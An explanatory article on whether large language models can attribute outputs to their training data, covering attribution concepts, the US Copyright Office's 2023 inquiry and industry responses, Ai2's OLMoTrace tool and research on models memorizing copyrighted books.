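# Can large language models cite their training data? Whether their opacity is a technical limit or a choice

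## What it would mean for a language model to cite its sources

A large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generates text from patterns in a very large collection of web pages, books, computer code and other text. Training data attribution is the task of identifying which documents in that collection an output depends on, and how strongly. Writers and publishers want it so they can get credit or payment when a model draws on their work. Readers want to check what a chatbot tells them, and engineers want to find the text behind a model's mistakes.

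AI companies and their trade bodies have said that nobody can trace an output back to its training documents. Critics answer that developers could have built and documented the models to make tracing possible. Part of this disagreement is about words, since "attribution" has several meanings and people who call a language model a "black box" may mean different obstacles.

### How training mixes documents together

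Before training, the developer's software splits every document into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. The model is a long mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given the start of a sentence, the formula yields a probability for each token that might come next. The training software compares these probabilities with the actual next token in the document and computes the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The software then calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. It shifts every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, then moves on to the next text.

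*microgpt*, a program the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in February 2026, fits the whole procedure into 200 lines of code. It has 4,192 weights and trains on people's first names, with single letters as its tokens. Counting a marker for the start and end of a name, there are 27 tokens, so an untrained model guesses among 27 options and has a loss of about 3.3. After 1,000 steps, with one name per step, the loss is about 2.37, roughly equivalent to guessing among eleven options. Commercial models have hundreds of billions of weights and train on trillions of tokens, but Karpathy says the core algorithm is the same.

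Suppose a model is trained on only two documents, and one of its weights starts at 0.500. An astronomy page contains the sentence "The Moon is 3,475 kilometres across", and correcting the model's errors on that page raises the weight by 0.020. A travel guide contains "The lake is 12 kilometres across", and correcting the errors there lowers the weight by 0.005. For that weight, the finished model stores only 0.515, with no record of the two changes or which page caused each. An increase of 0.012 followed by one of 0.003 would have produced the same weight.

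A log of the changes would be of limited help, because each change depends on the ones before it. The software calculated the travel guide's change with the weight at 0.520, where the astronomy page had left it. Without the astronomy page, the travel guide might have lowered the weight by only 0.002, to a final value of 0.498. In that case, the astronomy page raised the weight in the finished model by 0.017, although the log would show 0.020. In a real model, each change affects every later step. The log would also be enormous, since one number per weight per document comes to 10<sup>20</sup> numbers for a model with 100 billion weights and a billion training documents.

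Real training software blends documents more thoroughly than this. Karpathy's program sets the direction of each step from a running average of gradients, with 85 percent coming from earlier names and 15 percent from the current one. It then resets the gradient to zero without keeping a copy. Commercial developers process millions of tokens per step, so their software sums the effects of many documents before it changes any of the model's weights.

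Some of the training text does not come from outside authors. After the main phase, developers train the model further on sample conversations and then on its own answers, scored by people or other programs. Some developers also train on text from another model. In a 2024 blog post on crediting training data, Michael Weinberg asked whether credit should extend to the data used to train the models that helped prepare a training set, but left the question open.

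### Cause, support and disclosure

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates two ideas that different groups of researchers had both been calling attribution. Its example is a model that answers "What is the diameter of the moon?" with "3,475 kilometers".

Contributive attribution identifies the training documents that caused an answer, meaning that the answer would have differed without them. Testing a source means comparing a model trained on the full training set with one trained on the same set minus that source. For example, the full model might answer that the moon's diameter is "3,475 kilometers". Worledge and colleagues describe two ways to score the source. One measures the loss, which shows whether removing the source makes that answer more or less probable. The other compares what the two models'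 answers mean. If the model trained without the source answers "3,475,000 meters", the source gets no credit, because the claim is unchanged. If it answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source counts as a cause. Methods in use when they wrote measured the loss, so a document could earn a score even if removing it would leave the answer the same, word for word. Documents with no visible connection to the question can also score highly. A page on unit conversion might matter more to the moon answer than a page on astronomy.

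Corroborative attribution names a document that supports the answer by containing the same words, paraphrasing them or stating something from which the answer follows. The document need not have been in the training set, and if a different model gave the same answer, the same documents would support it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) keeps this pair of terms and notes that earlier work simply called the corroborative kind "citation". Retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches pages when a user asks a question, makes such links fairly easy to supply. *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026), a brief from Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known open licences, points out that what the model adds from its training remains as hard to source as before.

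An honest footnote in a history book cites a source that the historian read and that supports the claim. That may be why people expect the same of a chatbot's citation. But a language model can cite a source that supports its claim even if that source had no influence on what it wrote.

Disclosure means telling the public which texts a developer used, without linking any of them to a particular output. Weinberg imagines a model that ships with a text file listing all 3 billion or so of its sources. The file would credit every author in a literal sense, but a reader couldn't use it to find out where the model's figure for the moon's diameter came from. Even a developer willing to publish such a file might not be able to name the authors. Creative Commons gives the example of a web page with an article by one person, comments by another and images from a third, where the developer knows only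 the page's address.

Two hypothetical cases show how much the results can differ. In one, the model gives the correct diameter, which appears on thousands of training pages. In the other, the only training page that gives the diameter has the number in miles but labels it kilometers, and the model repeats the mistake.

| | Answer: "3,475 kilometers" | Answer: "2,159 kilometers" |
|---|---|---|
| Contributive attribution | Possibly no page, since the answer survives the loss of any one of them | The faulty page |
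| Corroborative attribution | Any of the thousands of pages, or a reference work outside the training set | The faulty page, but no reliable reference work |
| Disclosure | The full list of training documents | The same full list |

A reader checking a claim needs a source that supports it. An engineer trying to fix a wrong answer needs to know what caused it, and finding an encyclopedia entry that contradicts the answer does not explain where the error came from. The requirements are stricter for paying authors. Worledge and colleagues note that a compensation scheme would have to find all the contributing sources and return the same list each time the calculation is repeated.

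Some answers may need no attribution. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody needs a source for "grass is green", while newsworthy claims clearly need one, with a large gray area in between. The moon's diameter is close to common knowledge, whereas a newspaper's exclusive finding is not and is likely to appear on fewer pages. The paper also treats disclosure as a precondition for tracing individual outputs, and it is hard to see how anyone outside the company could trace them without it.

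Software labelled "attribution" could measure any of these things. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 methods, including some that use gradients, some that use the model's internal states and some that only look for overlapping words. Overlapping words may well be a useful clue to a cause, but they are not themselves a cause.

### Units of data and the leave-one-out test

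All of this depends on the unit of data, meaning whatever the test removes or credits as one source. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists units ranging from a single token, through a passage, a training example and a group of examples, to a whole domain. Most research uses the single example, but larger units are common where people care about ownership. In an MIT study of image generators, reported in Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026), the researchers treated everything by one artist as a unit and left out each of 744 artists in turn.

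Whether a source appears to matter can depend on how much is removed from the training data to test it. Removing one page that gives the moon's diameter will probably leave the model's answer unchanged because, as Creative Commons notes of training sets in general, the same information may appear in many places, but removing every such page should change the answer. A statement that "no source mattered" is therefore incomplete without the unit removed, such as a single page or every page that gives the same fact.

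The leave-one-out test is the most direct check of contributive attribution. Researchers remove one unit of data, retrain the model from the beginning with everything else the same, and ask the question again. This is easy for a small enough model. Karpathy's program takes about a minute on a laptop, and its 1,000 steps use 1,000 of the 32,033 names in its file, so testing each of those names would take about 17 hours. For a leading commercial model, the main phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the test needs a new run for every unit. MIT's *When AI art has no author* gives this as the reason earlier work relied on approximations such as influence functions, which are formulas that estimate the result of the test without any retraining.

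The leave-one-out test would have weaknesses even with an unlimited budget. Training involves chance, such as the random starting values of the weights, and Deng and colleagues warn that this makes evaluations by retraining less reliable. The answer might change by chance after one retraining, so a careful experimenter would repeat the run several times. The test can also fail to credit duplicates. If exactly two pages give the moon's diameter and either would be enough, removing one changes nothing, so neither gets credit. The Shapley value, which averages what each source contributes over every order in which the sources could be added, would give each page half the credit. The leave-one-out test correctly measures the effect of removing one page, but an author seeking payment may care about something else.

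### Three kinds of opacity

People who call a language model a black box sometimes mean only that the company will not show what is inside. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness and found a mean of 41, down 17 points from the year before. Some of that fall may reflect stricter indicators, but training data was also a weak area in both earlier editions. Developers can publish their weights and still score low, as Alibaba and DeepSeek did with 26 and 32. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, so firms differ in how much they reveal. Withholding is a choice in the sense that someone at the company decides to do it, but whether the reasons are good enough is disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that protecting trade secrets sometimes requires limits on disclosure, and Weinberg raises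 the worry that a full list of training data would serve as a roadmap for lawsuits.

Another obstacle is that ordinary training leaves no record in the weights that connects them with particular documents, even for the company's own engineers. OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* says that current systems "mathematically delete" the information that links source and prediction. OpenMined is a non-profit that promotes an alternative design, so it has an interest in describing the loss as complete. The wording is fair for the weights, but the developer may still have the documents and the training code, and could in principle use them to run the leave-one-out test. Whether the missing record is a technical limit depends on how accurately someone can reconstruct the link afterwards, and how much computation that takes. It is a choice if developers could train an equally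 capable model that keeps sources separate from the start.

The model's computation is also hard to understand. Even if a company published every document and every weight, researchers would struggle to explain why the model produced a given sentence, because it results from billions of multiplications that correspond to no ideas a person would recognise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood". This looks the most like a genuine limit, at least of present science, although developers choose how much effort to put into understanding their models. Attribution may not have to wait for that understanding. The leave-one-out test compares only the outputs, so it needs no theory of what happens inside the model. And even a perfect account of how the weights produce "3,475 kilometers" would not, on its own, show which page the figure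 came from.

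## The US Copyright Office's 2023 question and the answers it received

AI companies put their view of tracing on the public record in the autumn of 2023, in response to an inquiry by the US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress on copyright law. In *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), a notice dated August 30, the Office asked whether developers need permission to train on protected works and, if so, how they could pay for them. In Question 12, it asked whether it is "possible or feasible" to work out how much a particular work contributes to a particular output of a generative AI system.

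This is a question about contributive attribution, with a whole work as the unit of data. An answer has to state how much a book contributed, which can be measured by the change in the model's loss when the book is removed from training. If a model gives the answer "3,475 kilometers" a probability of 0.80, and the same model retrained without the book gives it 0.76, the loss rises from 0.223 to 0.274, so the book's contribution is 0.051.

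"Possible" and "feasible" also differ. The leave-one-out test is possible for a developer that kept its data, but running it for every book is hardly feasible. The Office asked about a "system", although its questions on storage and unlearning were about a "model". A chatbot that searches the web is a system that contains a model. Much of the later disagreement comes from companies having answered about the model while critics answered about the system.

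### What the technology companies said

The plainest denial is in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2023), filed by CCIA, a trade association of communications and technology firms. CCIA wrote that identifying a work's contribution is, as a general matter, "not possible" because of the enormous number of works used in training. It made a partial exception for a work that appears in many places online, since a model that trains on the same text repeatedly may seem to have memorized it. CCIA described this as an accidental distortion that developers try to prevent by deleting duplicates.

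A large training set could be an obstacle because searching it takes too much computation, or because each work's effect is too small to detect. CCIA did not say which it meant, but elsewhere in the filing it argued that each work's contribution is "de minimis", a legal term for too small to matter. As evidence, it noted that language models of the time trained on trillions of tokens and that one image dataset has nearly 6 billion pairs of images and text. This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can identify the contribution. It is a reasonable inference about the average work, but an average over everything a model writes is a poor guide to any one output. The mistaken moon diameter of 2,159 kilometers, for example, depends almost entirely on one faulty page, even if that page affects nothing else.

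CCIA's reply on unlearning further weakens the claim of impossibility. The Office had asked whether a model can "unlearn" what it gained from one work. CCIA answered that this is not presently feasible without fully retraining the model, which is too expensive. But the leave-one-out test requires a model retrained without the work. So for a developer that kept its data, "not possible" seems to mean too expensive. CCIA also said that unlearning might become economical in future, but it did not add that qualification to its answer to Question 12.

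Some of CCIA's evidence is about understanding a model's computation, which the leave-one-out test does not require. CCIA quoted the AI researcher Samuel Bowman, who wrote in 2023 that no technique could satisfactorily lay out the knowledge, reasoning or goals behind a model's output.

CCIA also opposed any duty to collect, keep and disclose records of training data outside litigation. It compared developers to film directors, who do not have to disclose the mood boards that inspired their sets. It also doubted that the records would be much use, because it would be difficult to trace how a system used each work. Yet CCIA had told the Office that outsiders without the dataset can get only inconclusive evidence that a model trained on a given work. Its argument against disclosure is a little too convenient, because nobody outside the company can attempt the tracing without disclosure.

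Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, instead rejected the idea that neural networks memorize documents and stitch them together. It wrote that, according to its own research, general "concepts" may drive a model's behavior. It acknowledged that a model can memorize portions of its training data in more limited circumstances, and said that it removes duplicates and filters outputs to inhibit this. Its reply ended there, without saying that attribution is impossible or mentioning the study its researchers had published that August, which estimated the influence of individual training texts on a model's outputs.

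The point about concepts suggests that a search for matching words would often miss the cause. But it doesn't answer the question, since a model could have acquired a general concept mostly from one textbook.

Meta's submission was similar. According to The Decoder, a news site, Meta described training as extracting statistical information from language, and said that its models do not store copyrighted data. All three organizations were arguing that training is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a license. That argument is easier to make for a model that holds only general patterns than for one that holds copies. Their technical statements may still be true, but they were writing as advocates, and none of them gave the Office a measurement of how much any work had contributed to any output.

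### Why rightsholders did not contest the point

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, objected to the question rather than to CCIA's answer. It called the question "wholly irrelevant" to whether training infringes copyright, because in its view the infringement happens when a developer copies a work without a license, whatever the model later writes. When an output resembles a work, a court presumes copying if the two are substantially similar and the developer had access to the work, so how much the work contributed to the output again makes no difference.

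OpenAI, on the opposing side, also relied on similarity. In a 2023 court motion that the Copyright Alliance quotes, OpenAI rejected the claim that every ChatGPT output is an infringing derivative of the training works even if it doesn't resemble them. Neither argument requires finding out what caused an output, which may help explain why the legal dispute produced so little evidence on Question 12.

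The Alliance did need proof of access, so it cared about disclosure. It asked for rules requiring developers to collect, keep and disclose records of the copyrighted works they train on without a license. It also complained that developers strip out metadata, the information attached to a work that helps to identify it, making it difficult or impossible for owners to learn whether a model trained on their work. If that is right, developers threw away some of the information needed to link an output to an author, and they could have kept it without any advance in attribution methods.

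### Small contributions and small payments

The Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments and drew on them in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025), which it released as a pre-publication version on May 9, 2025. According to the law firm Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training* (2025), the release came less than 24 hours before the dismissal of Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Office. Manatt found it unclear how much weight the report would have, but expected it to have some persuasive authority in court. The Office cautioned that its analysis covers only current circumstances and publicly available information, a serious restriction on a question about private companies' unpublished training data.

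The chapter on licensing discusses the contribution of single works in terms of payment. Meta told the Office that any fair royalty would be incredibly small because of the "insignificance of any one work" in a training set. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, predicted that a licensing scheme would be too expensive for all but the largest developers, yet pay almost nothing to the people who made the data. The venture capital firm a16z added that identifying the owners of much of the text on the web is essentially impossible.

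If a $100 million fund were split equally among 10 billion works, each would receive one cent, while paying $100 for each would cost $1 trillion. But people fall back on equal shares when they cannot measure contributions, so using them is not evidence that the contributions are equal. The U.S. Copyright Office notes, citing Apple's account of its own models, that a developer may give licensed material more weight in training than other data because of its quality.

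The Copyright Alliance replied that even low per-use royalties can add up to considerable money at high volume. That may be true, but paying per use requires knowing when a model has used a work, which is the problem raised in Question 12. Some schemes don't require this knowledge. Adobe pays a yearly bonus to artists whose stock images it used to train its Firefly image generator, and it can do so without knowing which images influenced which pictures. According to the Copyright Alliance, the bonus depends on how many images an artist submitted and how often customers licensed them in the preceding year.

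The Authors Guild, a writers' organization, agreed with the industry on one technical point, telling the Office that no technology yet exists to remove entire works at scale from a trained model. But it drew the opposite conclusion from CCIA, proposing that developers pay for past use because they could no longer undo it.

### The critics who call it a choice

In December 2023 Mike Loukides and Tim O'Reilly, of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, wrote in Project Syndicate that regulators should not accept the industry's claim of technical impossibility, and called the problem one of business models and ethics. They agreed with CCIA, however, that an output cannot be traced to training data. In their example, a model writing like Shakespeare begins with "To", which makes "be" a little more probable as the next word, and then "or". The words match Hamlet's speech, but Loukides and O'Reilly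 say that the model has only picked probable words and that nobody can connect them to the training data.

They may be too pessimistic about this example. If someone retrained the model without any copy or quotation of *Hamlet*, the probability of "or" after "To be" would presumably fall, and the size of the fall would measure the play's contribution. A word chosen by probability can still have a cause in the training data, because training on that data determined the probabilities.

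Loukides and O'Reilly base their argument that opacity is a choice on retrieval. An application can give the model a set of documents and tell it to use nothing else, so the operator knows which documents the response is based on. If a chatbot reproduced currency-conversion code from a programming book they had published, they say, it could credit the book and the operator could allocate royalties. They say the same of a novel in the style of Jesmyn Ward. The code example is convincing if the system retrieved the book. The novel is a harder case, because a model trained on Ward's books could imitate them without retrieving anything. Even in their best case, they write, the model supplies the language and grammar while the documents supply the content, so the writers it learned that language from go uncredited.

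In Creative Commons' July 2026 article *Attribution in the Age of AI*, Jack Hardinges and Irina Bejan reject the idea that the technology makes a lack of attribution inevitable. They expect AI systems to credit their sources "not perfectly, and not always", but enough to be useful. Bejan is not neutral about the remedy, because she works at OpenMined, which promotes its own design. Retrieval is again their best evidence. They cite the AI Disclosures Project, which audited search-enabled chatbots and attributed missing citations to design choices as well as technical limits. They also note that buyers in law, medicine and finance increasingly want an auditable trail showing what an answer was based on. This demand gives developers a reason to try, but it doesn't show that they can succeed with training data.

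Hardinges and Bejan concede that estimates of how much a training source contributed can be fairly accurate for small, simple models but quickly become unreliable as models grow, and that different methods are likely to disagree about the same source. One standard calculation, done exactly, needs a table whose number of entries is the square of the number of weights. For a model with 3 trillion weights, that is 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> entries, far more than anyone could store, so researchers use approximations. Even when they find an influential text, it is unlikely to have an author's name attached.

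To deal with the missing names, they propose planning for attribution before training, by curating the data and giving each item a persistent identifier. Any developer could do this, so not doing it is the clearest example in the dispute of opacity by choice. But an identifier only helps trace a document to its author and cannot show whether the document affected the model's answer.

The critics and the trade body, CCIA, contradict each other less than their tone implies, and both could be right. CCIA was describing models that developers had already trained, while the critics mostly describe what developers could have built around those models or in place of them.

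### Four claims that evidence could test

People who say attribution is impossible may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

One claim is that **the data are unknown**. This is often true for outsiders, but if the developer could produce a particular model's training documents under a court order, the ignorance is a result of secrecy. The documents' authors may still be unknown, as a16z and Creative Commons both say. An auditor could measure this by drawing 1,000 documents at random from the training set and counting how many have an identifiable author or publisher. A low count would be an obstacle to payment, but it would not prevent an engineer from finding the page behind a wrong answer.

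Another claim is that **the computation is too costly**. Whether it is depends on the price and the purpose. Suppose tracing one output cost $100. A court examining 50 disputed outputs would spend $5,000, which is little by the standards of a copyright case, but a chatbot service tracing a million answers a day would spend $100 million a day. The price also depends on the method, so a figure from 2023 may no longer hold.

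Another possibility is that **the estimates are unreliable**. Researchers can test this by retraining a model without the source and comparing the result with what the method predicted. They can do this for small models and see whether the agreement worsens as the models get bigger. Nobody can afford enough retraining to check the largest models, so any statement about accuracy there, favorable or not, is partly an extrapolation. Disagreement between methods is weaker evidence of unreliability, because two methods may be measuring different things.

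The remaining claim is that **no single source is responsible**. CCIA's "de minimis" and Meta's "insignificance" are versions of it, and Anthropic's remark about general concepts suggests something similar. Researchers could test it by removing one source and retraining, then repeating this with larger and larger groups of related sources to see at what size the answer changes. Random variation between training runs would make small effects hard to detect. If that variation typically moves the loss on an answer by 0.05, and removing a source raises it by 0.005, researchers would need about 800 runs with the source and 800 without it to distinguish the effect from noise with reasonable confidence. A real contribution of that size might therefore be too expensive for anyone to detect.

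If removing any one source leaves the model's answer unchanged, no single source is responsible for that answer, and a better formula won't find one. A method that scored every source close to zero would then be correct, even if it looked useless to an author hoping for payment. The result would apply only to the outputs and units of data that the researchers tested, and only to models that blend their sources in training, a practice OpenMined wants developers to change.

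## OLMoTrace: matching a model's words to its published training text

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes the text it uses to train its OLMo family of language models. In April 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a free tool that takes an answer from an OLMo model and highlights phrases that appear word for word in the training data. A user can click on a phrase and read the documents that contain it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as the first to find such matches in real time across a full training set of several trillion tokens.

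The largest model the tool covered at launch has 32 billion weights and a training set of 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool searches the whole set, including the 1.6 billion tokens of sample conversations and other material from the last stage of training.

### Searching a sorted list

The average answer in Ai2's speed test was 458 tokens long. An answer of that length contains about 105,000 runs of consecutive tokens, and checking each run against the whole training set would take far too long. OLMoTrace avoids this with infini-gram, an index built around a suffix array (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024, *Infini-gram*). A suffix array lists every position in a text, sorted by the words that start at that position.

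Suppose the entire training set is the nine-word text "the moon is small but the moon is bright". Sorting its positions alphabetically gives this list:

| Starts at word | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|
| 9 | bright |
| 5 | but the moon is bright |
| 8 | is bright |
| 3 | is small but the moon is bright |
| 7 | moon is bright |
| 2 | moon is small but the moon is bright |
| 4 | small but the moon is bright |
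| 6 | the moon is bright |
| 1 | the moon is small but the moon is bright |

The suffix array is the left-hand column: 9, 5, 8, 3, 7, 2, 4, 6, 1. The index stores only these numbers and the original text, since the software can use each number to look up the words at that position. All occurrences of a phrase are adjacent in the list. "The moon" occupies the last two rows, so it occurs twice, at words 6 and 1. To find those rows, the software checks the middle entry, discards the half of the list that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching nine entries takes at most four steps, and searching 4.6 trillion takes about 42.

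Now suppose a model writes "the moon is cold". The full phrase is not in the text, but the search still ends where it would belong, between "the moon is bright" and "the moon is small". One of these two neighbors always shares the most opening words with the phrase. Here both share three, so a single search finds that the longest match starting at "the" is "the moon is". OLMoTrace runs this search from every token of the answer in parallel, then discards any match, such as "moon is", that lies inside a longer one.

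The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for the position, so 4.6 trillion tokens need about 32 terabytes. Ai2 keeps the index on 40 terabytes of solid-state disk attached to a rented machine with 64 virtual processors and 256 gigabytes of memory. The search doesn't need the specialised chips that run language models. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the matches and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds per answer on average. Building an index for an earlier collection of 1.4 trillion tokens took about 48 hours on one machine with 128 processors.

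A training set ten times larger would need ten times the disk space. Searching it would take roughly ten times as many disk reads, because the software splits the index into pieces of limited size and searches each one, but more machines could share that work. The size of the training set doesn't prevent the software from finding matching text, although CCIA gave size as the reason tracing is impossible.

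### Choosing which matches to show

Most matches are uninformative because phrases like "one of the most" are common. OLMoTrace first drops any match that runs past the end of a sentence or starts or stops in the middle of a word. It then scores the rest by multiplying each token's share of the training data. Three tokens that each make up one in 100 of the data score one in a million, while two that each make up one in 100,000 score one in 10 billion. The two-token phrase counts as more distinctive because its score is lower, even though it is shorter. OLMoTrace keeps the lowest-scoring matches, up to 5 percent of the number of tokens in the answer, or 23 for an answer of average length. Ai2 first tried keeping the longest matches, but this brought up less relevant documents.

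For each remaining phrase, the tool fetches up to ten documents that contain it, chosen at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping phrases and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that favors documents that share many words with the user's question and the model's answer, especially uncommon words.

To check the ranking, a human expert scored documents from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). For an early version of the tool, the top document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. Ai2 then switched to automatic scoring by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gave the same version 1.73 and 1.28, and used GPT-4o's scores to guide further adjustments. The final version got 1.82 and 1.50 from GPT-4o, with 63 percent of top documents scoring 2 or 3. The paper reports no human scores for the final version, and because Ai2 tuned the tool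 using GPT-4o's scores, a person might not notice some of the gain. The scores also measure only whether a document is on the right topic, not whether it influenced the answer.

HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* lists three models that the tool worked with at launch: OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and OLMoE 1B 7B Instruct. Ai2 later extended it to Olmo 3. In its November 2025 announcement, *Olmo 3*, updated that December for Olmo 3.1, Ai2 promises "full traceability back to training data". The software developer Simon Willison also quotes Ai2 as saying that Olmo 3 "integrates with OlmoTrace". These announcements link the tool only to Ai2's own models, and they don't establish which models it covers in late 2026.

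That restriction comes from access to data. Liu and colleagues say the method would work for any model if the company running it has the full training set, and they have released the core of the software for anyone to use. A commercial developer could therefore show its users matching passages without publishing the rest of its training data, but outsiders would have to wait for disclosure rules. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Ai2's openness has a drawback, because the tool makes it easier to find copyrighted, private or offensive material in the training data.

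### What a match proves

A match proves that the phrase was in the training data. HKUST Library, at a university in Hong Kong, says the tool helps answer the question "Where did you learn that?" Ai2's launch post, *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025), says more cautiously that people can inspect where a model "may have learned" to produce certain words. In the OLMoTrace paper, Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as a cause of the answer, or even as evidence or citations for it, which rules out both contributive and corroborative attribution.

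A match might not support the model's answer. If a model writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the tool could find those exact words in an article that begins "It is a myth that". In one of Ai2's examples, OLMo said that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool doesn't verify this claim, but it helps users check it themselves by letting them open a matching page, read the surrounding text and often follow a link to the original website.

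It is harder to establish whether the model learned the phrase from the document. In another of Ai2's examples, OLMo solved a math competition problem, and one line of its calculation appeared word for word in the training data. The model may have memorized that line, or it may have learned the general formula from thousands of other exercises and would have written the same line anyway, since there are few ways to write it.

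People's writing produces matches too. Liu, Min and colleagues compared human-written documents with a separate collection of 360 billion tokens, from which they had removed anything that overlapped heavily with the documents. At a typical point in a document, the preceding six tokens appeared in the same order somewhere in the collection. The writers had presumably not copied these phrases. OLMo's training set is about 13 times larger, so a match of six or seven tokens is close to what one would expect in anyone's writing.

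The tool also misses a source if the model rewords it. A model could learn the Moon's diameter from a page that says "the Moon measures 3,475 km from side to side", then give an answer that shares no distinctive phrase with that page. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested a similar problem in code, where variables can be renamed without changing what a program does. Each new name breaks a long match into shorter ones that many files share. For snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method, HST, on a measure of how high the true source ranked. It did better than HST on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. These tests were preliminary, and the researchers left OLMoTrace out of their main comparison because of the results.

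Even when there are matches, they may not be in the part of the answer a reader wants to trace. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the method to an OLMo model's answers to moral questions in several languages and found little word-for-word overlap in any of them. About 86 percent of the matched tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation, and about 1 percent in its decision. A decision takes only a few words, so it could hardly contain many matches, but this also makes it hard to trace because it has no distinctive wording to search for.

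### Memorized books

Long matches are much better evidence. A page of a novel is too long to reproduce by coincidence, so a model that writes one out must have memorized it, meaning that its weights make that exact sequence of words unusually probable. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. It tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated e-books that Meta used to train its Llama models.

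The researchers gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this test about every ten characters through the book. The probability is normally very small because it is the product of the probabilities of all 50 tokens. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90 percent chance would reproduce the whole passage only 0.5 percent of the time. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 percent.

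Most of the models memorized very little of most of the books, but a few books were memorized almost completely. The table shows how much of two books each of three models could reproduce when Cooper and colleagues required a probability of at least 1 percent.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
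| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

All three models trained on Books3. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, and it could generate a near-exact copy of *Harry Potter* from a few opening words. Its memorization rate across random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6 percent, but a low average doesn't rule out extensive memorization of individual books. The 200 books can't be used to estimate that average because the researchers picked half of them deliberately, including popular titles and books by authors who were suing.

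Cooper and colleagues list removing duplicates, the remedy CCIA mentioned, among the training choices that affect memorization. They found that newer Llama models typically memorized more of particular books than older ones of similar size, and that models of similar size from other companies memorized much less. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49 percent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 4 percent for a DeepSeek model and 6 percent for one from Alibaba. Nobody fully understands why models memorize some texts and not others, but developers' decisions evidently affect how much a model memorizes.

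To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers ran the same test on books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. In one novel, the model had about a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of producing the most likely passage. This is close to a leave-one-out test that leaves out an entire work, since it shows what a model does with a book it has never seen. The comparison is inexact because the books differ, but a difference in style could hardly explain the gap between 1 in 10 quadrillion and the 1 in 100 or better that Llama 3.1 70B gives to passages from most of *Harry Potter*.

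Memorization therefore shows what text a model learned, but may not show which document the text came from. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, but it could reproduce four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including passages in which Coates quotes the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 very likely learned them from websites. The Llama models, which were trained on the book, gave the same stretches high probabilities, but they may also have learned them elsewhere. They might still have memorized those quotations if the e-book had been removed from their training data.

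These figures are also minimums. When Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 800 tokens of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* instead of 50, the share of the book it could reproduce rose from about 12.5 percent to nearly 80 percent. Later work by some of the same researchers found that many apparent failures were near-exact copies, with a changed comma or a different spelling. These measurements take a lot of computing. The study used 394 days of graphics-processor time to test 0.1 percent of Books3. At that rate, testing the whole collection would take more than 1,000 years of processor time, although developers could spread the work over thousands of chips.

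### When weights hold a copy

The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley and the Yale computer scientist A. Feder Cooper, who both worked on the study, have since asked what memorization means in law. If a model's weights contain a copy of a book, making the model or letting someone download it could infringe copyright even if nobody ever prompts the model for the text. Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that US courts will say the weights hold a copy only if someone can get the work out with relatively little effort.

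US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed" in a form stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it. Weights are stable, and it does not matter that they look nothing like a book, since a digital file doesn't either. The difficulty is that a model may produce a text on one attempt and something else on the next. Lemley and Cooper compare this with Microsoft Word, which contains every letter needed to write *Hamlet* but not the play itself, because a user would have to type it in to get it out.

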